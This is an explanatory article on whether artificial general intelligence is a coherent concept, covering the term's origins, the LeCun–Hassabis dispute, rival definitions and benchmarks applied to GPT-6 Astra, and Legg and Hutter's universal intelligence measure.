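# Whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent concept, and whether fast and slow processing produce it

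## The term AGI and what is disputed about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do many different kinds of task. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI laboratories, are working towards AGI, and in September 2026 OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that it had arrived. Researchers disagree about what "general" means here, and some think the term makes no sense because every intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised. Others answer that people are general in a clear sense and that machines can be too. Some of them add that generality comes from combining quick intuitive judgement with slow deliberate thought.

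### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 as the draft of a talk. He feared that factories able to copy themselves would let a country multiply its arsenal within days, so starting late would be dangerous for any rival, and he thought advanced AI could lead to the same arms race. Military automation, he wrote, had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain". By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or outdo the brain in speed and complexity, can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not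 have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

Gubrud therefore specified the tasks over which his systems were to be general. The set of tasks over which someone calls a system general is its task scope, and much of the later dispute arises because people don't state it. Gubrud's task scope was very wide but not unlimited.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and a second group later arrived at it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and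 the book came out under that title in 2005. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that Gubrud joined an online discussion around 2005 to say that he had used the term first, and that, as Legg remembers it, the group did not know who he was.

The group wanted a name that would separate their ambition from what AI had become. By 2000, according to Huxiu, people were calling almost anything AI, including the voice guides in shopping centres. Building a machine that could really think had gone out of fashion in the 1990s; Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that anyone who even talked about it looked like "a nutcase". The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured the term "strong AI", but Goertzel thought its natural opposite, "weak", was needlessly insulting to a system like Deep Blue, which played chess well.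 Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it recalled the general factor in psychology, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term AGI, never thought it was exact. He writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system has limits and solves some kinds of problem better than others. Critics now use nearly the same premise against the term, but Goertzel concludes from it that generality comes in degrees and some systems have more of it than others.

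The meaning has since drifted. Many people now use "AGI" to mean an intelligence beyond the human level, or a conscious one, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser. Breadth is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas considers the first large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) to have been general already, though they could barely put a sentence together. OpenAI defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites both that definition and press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

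The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither speaker gave a definition, a test or a threshold when making the September 2026 announcements, which followed the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that AGI was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. According to Huxiu, at about the same time Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company was not quite there, while Mark Chen, its head of research, said that it had covered 80 percent of the distance.

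### LeCun and Hassabis, December 2025

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has repeatedly criticised the term AGI. "I hate that term", he told an audience at Columbia University in October 2024 (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He said that humans are highly specialised and that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. His point seems to be that a mind cannot see what lies outside its own reach, so it will feel general to itself whatever its limits are. In Paris in February 2025, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead (transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

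LeCun made the version of his argument that drew a public reply in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, he called general intelligence "complete BS". *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, in The Decoder, reports his reasoning. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is itself specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and people lack the speed and memory for that. Machines have both and beat us easily, but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

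Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the term "universal intelligence" in 2007 for the ability to act well across all computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program could in principle simulate. Hassabis did not claim that people have this ability. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but called brains "extremely general" because of what they could learn given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he granted that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, may not play perfectly, but called it amazing that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and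 gathering.

Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out his side's case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that they have confused anything, because they think people fall short of both universal intelligence and Hassabis's general intelligence, evolution having fitted us to the skills we needed to survive. The paper returns to the example of Carlsen, describing him as the best member of a species that is bad at chess, since a program that plays far better than he does is not hard to write. They would drop AGI as the field's goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't.

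LeCun and Hassabis can both be right in how they use chess, because they are making different points. LeCun is discussing how well people perform at one task compared with what is possible, while Hassabis is discussing how many different things people take up, including things nothing in their past prepared them for. A mind could be mediocre at a thousand pursuits and still arguably be broad.

LeCun's complaint about AGI can be read as one about terminology. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, notes that he also expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent, which is what most people would call AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that the dispute is only about a word. They reply that semantics matter a great deal in naming the goal of a whole field, because researchers who take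 people as the model of generality will set out to copy people and aim too low. That may be so, but it is a reason to call the word misleading, and a misleading word can still have a definite meaning. The term "koala bear", for example, refers to a specific animal even though koalas are not bears.

### Five faults a term can have

In arguments over AGI, "incoherent" covers at least five separate complaints, some much more serious than others.

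The most serious problem is self-contradiction, where the parts of a term exclude one another, as in "married bachelor". Anyone who knows what the words mean can tell without looking that there are none. Goldfeder and colleagues make this charge against François Chollet, an AI researcher who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Chollet wrote in 2019 that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call "an inherent contradiction of terminology". It is a contradiction if "general" has to mean "without any limit", but in ordinary speech it seldom does. A general store, for example, does not sell everything.

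Ambiguity is a milder and more common problem. A "biweekly" meeting can take place twice a week or once a fortnight, so two colleagues can agree on every other fact about it and still turn up on different days. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that AGI is ambiguous in this way, with dozens of related but different definitions in use. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The same paper cites expert forecasts that show how much wording can matter. The experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but gave 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour was as likely as not, although most readers would take the two descriptions to mean nearly the same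 thing.

More definitions may not resolve this disagreement. The paper compares intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts. Applying the word for such a concept to something is partly a way of praising it, and the thing praised has many parts. Rival camps know that the others use the word differently, and they turn this to their advantage.

A vague term has one meaning but no sharp border. Dusk, for example, has no exact first minute, though noon is clearly before it and midnight clearly after. "Human-level" is vague in this way, and so is "most" in OpenAI's definition unless someone says how to count kinds of work. When Chen says that OpenAI is 80 percent of the way to AGI, he is estimating the distance to a point that nobody has specified. Vagueness alone is not a flaw, since most useful words are vague.

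The word "general" in AGI is incomplete until someone specifies a range of tasks, just as "all-purpose" flour is for all purposes only within baking. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about "human-level intelligence". It argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ by culture, age, schooling and available tools, and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them or agreed way to combine the results. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This conclusion holds for the phrase on its own, but it is much weaker against a definition that specifies which people, tasks and tools are meant.

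Lastly, a term can be empty, meaning that it is clear but nothing could satisfy it. The standard example is "perpetual-motion machine", which contains no contradiction but describes something physics rules out. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that AGI is empty in this way whenever its scope is everything computable, because a system with finite energy cannot be good at infinitely many tasks. They base this partly on the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning methods. Hassabis also accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion from it.

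A speaker can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended, and relativity by stating the scope. Vagueness requires at most an agreed threshold. Only self-contradiction and emptiness are reasons to abandon a term, and even then another definition may avoid the problem. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be consistent, feasible and assessable. The first two requirements rule out self-contradiction and emptiness. The third is different, because a concept can be sound even if nobody can measure it. For example, there is a definite number of fish in the Atlantic at a given moment, though nobody can count them.

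LeCun's remarks fall under several of these charges. His claim that general intelligence does not exist is a charge of emptiness, and his claim that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" sounds like a charge of self-contradiction. His word "misnomer" fits none of the five.

### Fast and slow processing

Fast processing is quick, automatic judgement, the kind by which people recognise a friend's face without any feeling of having worked it out. Slow processing is deliberate, step-by-step thought, as in drawing up a seating plan for guests who cannot stand each other. Psychologists call the two System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2. In AI the terms are borrowed and a little looser: fast processing is an answer from one pass through a trained network, and slow processing is search, or written-out reasoning, that spends more computation on the problem. A chess player uses both, when a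 promising move springs to mind and the player then checks it reply by reply. (The tree exploration for which LeCun says people lack the memory is the slow part.)

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a small program with no neural network, in which the division of labour between pattern-matching and search is easy to see. Pattern-matchers guide a search for the rule behind an abstract visual puzzle. The program solves about 13 percent of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of such puzzles, which is respectable for half a minute of ordinary computing per task. This result covers only one family of puzzles, and the claim that fast and slow processing together produce *general* intelligence is much broader.

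Whether that claim is true is one of three disputed questions. The others are whether the concept of AGI is coherent, given the five ways it might fail to be, and whether human intelligence is specialised to what survival required. People tend to argue all three at once, but answering one need not settle the others. For example, someone could accept that evolution shaped the mind for survival and still call it general over a stated scope, or find the concept of AGI clear but doubt that a machine can get there by adding slow thought to fast.

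## How definitions of AGI are built and where they conflict

A definition of AGI has to specify at least four things: which tasks count, whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them, which people to compare it with, and how much time, data, computing power and outside help it may use. Most published definitions specify one or two of these, and readers fill in the rest differently.

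Goldfeder and colleagues map the well-known definitions along two axes. The first runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Definitions at different points on either axis describe very different machines. On the first axis, for example, a system that could already do every job in an office might never learn another, and one that could learn all of those jobs might be useless at first.

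The map leaves out how well the system has to do the tasks. Magnus Carlsen and a child who learned the moves last week can both play chess. The map also leaves out the resources the system may use. A student who passes an exam in two hours from memory has shown more than one who takes a month with the textbook open. *The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, includes both in its notation. AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) means that system A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives how often each task comes up, a scoring rule Π, and a budget B. The budget limits computation, memory, practice examples, time and the use of outside tools.

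### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which humans. Outperforming the median translator is much easier than outperforming the one a careful client would hire.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works. But they point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as empathy and other emotional skills, have no clear price, and that law or ethics may keep a system out of a job it is able to do. They also doubt that OpenAI means to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. A further difficulty is that prices change. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, it loses much of its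 value, so the list of valuable tasks could shrink towards those that machines still do badly. What counts as AGI therefore depends on whether "most" refers to the work people were paid for in 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, or to the work they are paid for now.

Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. They rate a system's breadth as narrow or general and its performance at one of five levels. An Emerging system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue, for example, was Exceptional but narrow. A general system earns a level only if it reaches it on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays at the Competent level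 but was below that level on most other tasks.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so the bar is higher than it looks. Most people can't play the violin, so someone who can barely play a tune is above the median of the whole population but probably near the bottom among violinists. If the list contains enough specialised tasks, no human would count as a Competent general intelligence, since nobody is at once an average tax lawyer, an average radiologist and an average composer. Whether this happens depends on the list, which Morris and colleagues do not supply. They also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass and whether the people in the comparison may use tools.

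The ladder helps compare other definitions. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to the Exceptional level and Legg's, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, to the Competent level. A system that reached only the Competent level would therefore be AGI under Legg's definition but not under OpenAI's. One drawback is that a ladder suggests orderly progress from level to level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of that assumption. She points to "savant" systems, which are far above people in some areas and far below them in others.

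*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". To make this measurable, it lists ten cognitive abilities worth 10 percent each. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to go together. Many of the tasks that test these abilities are easy for people, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day or finding the way through a maze.

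| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

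The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition gives scores for only these two models. Both scored zero for storing new memories. Users can work around this by giving a model a very long text to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the weakness. They also think that looking up facts on the web hides models' inability to recall them reliably.

The total depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is only one of many reasonable choices. GPT-5 would score 66 percent if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50 percent if the three memory abilities did.

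Adding the scores together is a bigger problem than weighting them. A system with full marks for everything except long-term storage would total 90 percent, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very weak ability lowers the result sharply. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four topics and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but its geometric mean is 6.3 if a tiny positive number replaces the zero. Without that replacement its geometric mean would be zero, as would GPT-5's across the ten abilities.

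Another way to combine scores in Majumdar's paper is to take the highest score that a system reaches on nearly all tasks. Suppose a system does 90 percent of tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely. Its average is 0.9, but the highest score it reaches on at least 95 percent of tasks is zero. The same system can therefore rate very high or very low, depending on whether generality means a high average or an absence of large gaps.

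Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills from their definition of AGI and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition still has a gap, because it leaves out independent action but does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

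ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Existing skill is not enough, so a model that knew all of medicine but needed a million examples to learn a new card game would not qualify. Requiring "any" skill is also stricter than requiring "most", since a single human skill that a system could not learn would rule it out.

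| Definition | Tasks | Doing or learning | Human comparison | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Doing | Not specified | Not specified |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Most cognitive tasks | Doing, with learning among the tasks | Median adult who has the skill | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten groups of cognitive tests | Doing, with learning among the tests | Well-educated adult | Speed tested, cost not limited |
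| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | Learning | Humans in general | No more than humans need |

### GPT-6 Astra under the four definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman did not give a definition, so others can only compare his claim with the published ones.

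The claim is unproven under OpenAI's own charter. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores on several tests of practical work: 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures do not settle whether Astra outperforms people, and no such test samples most of the economy. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes further in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, saying that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

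Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, because ChatGPT was one three years earlier. Whether it has reached the Competent level is harder to decide. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that it barely has. That may be right, but it is a judgement, because there is no agreed list of tasks to measure against.

Nobody has published a score for Astra on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Astra's most impressive result is 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. That would not lift its score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. GPT-5 lost points mostly in memory, vision and speed. If Astra still cannot store new long-term memories, it cannot score above 90 percent.

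Astra's case looks best under ARC Prize's definition. With an adapter supplied by OpenAI, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on these games would not prove AGI, and the games are a small sample of "any skill". Whether Astra learned them "efficiently" also depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or computing power, since R&D World notes that the result took substantial computation.

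A definition also needs a rule for what counts as one system. Astra scores 99.9 percent with the adapter, which preserves its reasoning between requests, but 62.7 percent on the same games without it. The AGI Society raises a similar point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. OpenAI as a company therefore had an ability that Astra had not demonstrated.

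Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such a failure would count heavily only under a definition that requires all human abilities. Astra could fail at tying shoelaces and still meet OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

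Critics can be as loose with definitions as the companies are. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester points out that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in this argument used ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage instead. Marcus and Brundage had agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten look more like tests for superintelligence.

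A disputed definition is especially awkward in a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration. Microsoft also kept rights to later models through 2032. By May 2026, Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reported that an amendment had made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, again through 2032. Microsoft's exclusivity therefore no longer depends on a panel's decision about whether AGI has arrived.

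### Earlier claims that AGI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same claim about the chatbots of 2023, three years before Brockman, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, and they did explain what they meant. Earlier programs did only the task or fixed set of tasks that engineers had trained them for. The new models could discuss almost any topic in dozens of languages and handle images as well as text. Above all, they could take on a task their designers had never imagined if a user described it or gave a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slower and less reliable than later computers, but people could already program it to do different kinds of calculation.

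The comparison works if breadth is all that matters. Morris and colleagues reply that generality also requires some level of performance, since a model that attempts mathematics but is often wrong hasn't mastered it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly anticipate this objection by describing general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, for which a single yes or no makes little sense. But a scorecard alone can't support their title's claim that AGI is "here", because it sets no threshold for AGI.

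In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They treat the evidence as cumulative. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes their three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires expert feats such as an olympiad gold medal and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the first two tiers, and that nobody should require the third because hardly any humans meet it.

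They also consider the possibility that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, a view close to LeCun's. They call it coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to their question than to their answer, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. A machine that looked up its answers there would behave perfectly but understand nothing. Maudlin argues that when people infer intelligence from one another's behaviour, they also know that the other person has a similar brain and is not cheating. This is a serious objection to calling the machine intelligent, but a weaker one to calling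 it general, since the table would cover every topic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call the objection prescriptive, because it concerns how a system must be built. They argue that a good enough test should suffice, and that anyone unhappy with the test should improve it. But improving the test would not rule out Maudlin's table, which would pass any test conducted by typing.

Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues change their definition partway through. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues say that requiring those tasks is biased towards humans. Story seems to be right, and Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

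Definitions conflict over autonomy in the same way. Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Such an oracle would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which specifies "highly autonomous" systems.

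Critics object that a child learns a concept from a few examples while a language model needs a vast number. Chen and colleagues answer that this difference is irrelevant, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is correct about chess. But ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so the disagreement is over the definition and more test results would not resolve it.

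Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that Chen and colleagues mistake test scores for generality. Companies train models on material that resembles the tests, and a model trained this way may do badly when conditions change slightly. In a comparison they describe, people and language models often gave news sources similar reliability ratings, but people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, whereas the models still gave confident verdicts. This is good evidence that matching answers can come from different ways of judging, and it suggests where models may go wrong on less familiar material.

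Their other arguments are weaker. They discount AI's success on open mathematical problems because, they say, it came from recombining known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure questions. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof later in the year makes that harder to maintain. They also claim that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations and that others have since weakened the definition. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already covered industrial and military work, so performance at work was part of the idea from the start.

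### Whether the definitions are incoherent

The definitions conflict, but that does not show that any one of them is incoherent. Goldfeder and colleagues make the stronger claim that the individual definitions fail. They test seven quoted definitions against their three criteria and conclude that none meets all three. They judge four inconsistent, including Chollet's and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because each covers only some tasks or takes human ability as its model of generality. They judge two infeasible: Legg and Hutter's measure of success across all computable environments and the general formula of Morris and colleagues. They judge the remaining one impossible to assess.

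That last quotation is the sentence from OpenAI's charter. Goldfeder and colleagues also list it among the four inconsistent definitions, where they attribute it to Morris and colleagues, who had quoted it. They fault it in one entry because paid work is only a subset of tasks, and in the other because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tests. The two verdicts are compatible, since they note that some definitions have several faults and that they list only one for each, but the table doesn't show which fault matters most.

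The larger difficulty is that no definition could pass Goldfeder and colleagues' test. They call a definition infeasible if its scope is everything computable, and inconsistent if its scope is anything smaller, because it is then not truly general. This dilemma arises only if "general" means "universal". Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult. That standard is consistent and well-educated adults already meet it, so the remaining objection is only to the label "general".

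The critics' verdict on Morris and colleagues does not follow even from the critics' own premises. The definition from Morris and colleagues refers to a wide range of tasks at or above human level, and a wide range can be finite. Building a system that performs well on all of them may be very expensive, but that is an engineering question, which the argument that finite energy cannot cover infinitely many tasks does not answer.

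A fairer criticism of OpenAI's charter is that its definition is hard to assess, since nobody has a list of all paid work or a way to test a machine on most of it. Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning avoid this problem because they have a natural measure, which is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But someone still has to choose the tasks. A system might learn board games in minutes but take months to learn to comfort a grieving customer, so its average speed would depend on how many tasks of each kind the examiner includes.

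Majumdar reaches a more careful conclusion, that claims of AGI without a stated set of tasks and resources are "not false but undefined". Part of the argument is that a universal problem solver is impossible, because no computer can solve every problem that someone could state precisely. For example, no computer can decide for every program whether it will ever stop running. If someone narrows the tasks until success becomes possible, Majumdar argues, the choice of tasks supplies all of the claim's content. That is true, but people can still use a word like "tall", even though its meaning depends on whether they are describing jockeys or basketball players.

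Two of the paper's mathematical results seem more threatening. One is that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can take away a system's status as an AGI. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that 1 percent of the probability moves from some tasks to others. The average score can then fall by at most 0.01, so a system judged on its average can lose its status only if it was no more than 0.01 above the pass mark. The score can fall much further if every task may change a little, as when an examiner rewords all the questions, because a brittle system might then fail many of them. That would be a fault in the system, which the definition would have helped to expose.

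The other result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. In particular, a system cannot reliably certify itself. The argument resembles Rice's theorem in computer science, which says that no program can correctly answer a given non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. The result does not show that AGI is an incoherent concept, because Rice's theorem also applies to clear questions, such as whether a program will ever print the letter Q. People can still test particular systems and learn a good deal about them.

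The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers the charge of incoherence by reading "general" as "not specific", as in "general practitioner". Such a doctor does not confine herself to one organ or disease, but she still cannot cure everything. On this reading, human specialisation does not rule out human generality, and the question becomes how wide a range of tasks a system covers.

Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, defended the term in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving there doesn't need to know its exact borders until they get close. This is a good answer to the complaint that AGI is vague, and it explains why the argument became so heated in September, when some people thought AGI had been reached. But the comparison assumes that everyone is driving to the same place. A system could outperform people at most paid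 work and still need far more practice than they do to learn a new skill. It would be an AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by ARC Prize's, however precisely each drew its border.

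## Mathematical measures of general intelligence

Most verbal definitions of AGI don't specify which tasks count. Two mathematical measures try to specify them, in nearly opposite ways. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter count every task a computer could set. François Chollet counts only tasks that matter to people, and measures how efficiently a system learns them rather than how well it does them.

### Universal intelligence

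In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into a single one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a number called the reward, which works like points in a game. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and no environment gives more than 1 in total.

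Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a particular idealised computer, the reference machine. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in that program's length halves the weight.

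The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter also think that the no free lunch theorem does not apply to their measure, because the theorem assumes equal weights.

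An environment can be complex in the sense used here and still be very easy, such as a world with elaborate weather and politics that gives the agent full reward whatever it does.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. But no program can compute K for every string. Finding a program that prints the string shows only that K is no larger than that program's length. Showing that no shorter program would work requires running all the shorter ones, and some of them may run forever without anyone being able to tell. Legg and Hutter therefore present universal intelligence as a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities, which statisticians can't fully test because they can check for many regularities but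 never all of them.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. As Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI treats every program as a possible description of its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else. It then calculates the reward each course of action would bring under each remaining program, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan. Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any task that can be learned. Nobody can build it, though, because its weights depend on K. A computer could only approximate its choices more and more closely, with no way to confirm that it had reached the right one.

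Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible, partly on grounds like these. But the formula gives every agent a score, and the scale can be meaningful even if no agent reaches the top. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter also prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A long enough finite table of AIXI's first moves in every situation would do this, although nobody has a way to compile one. Such a table resembles the giant lookup machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Legg and Hutter accept the comparison and say that they care only about how well an agent performs, not how it works inside.

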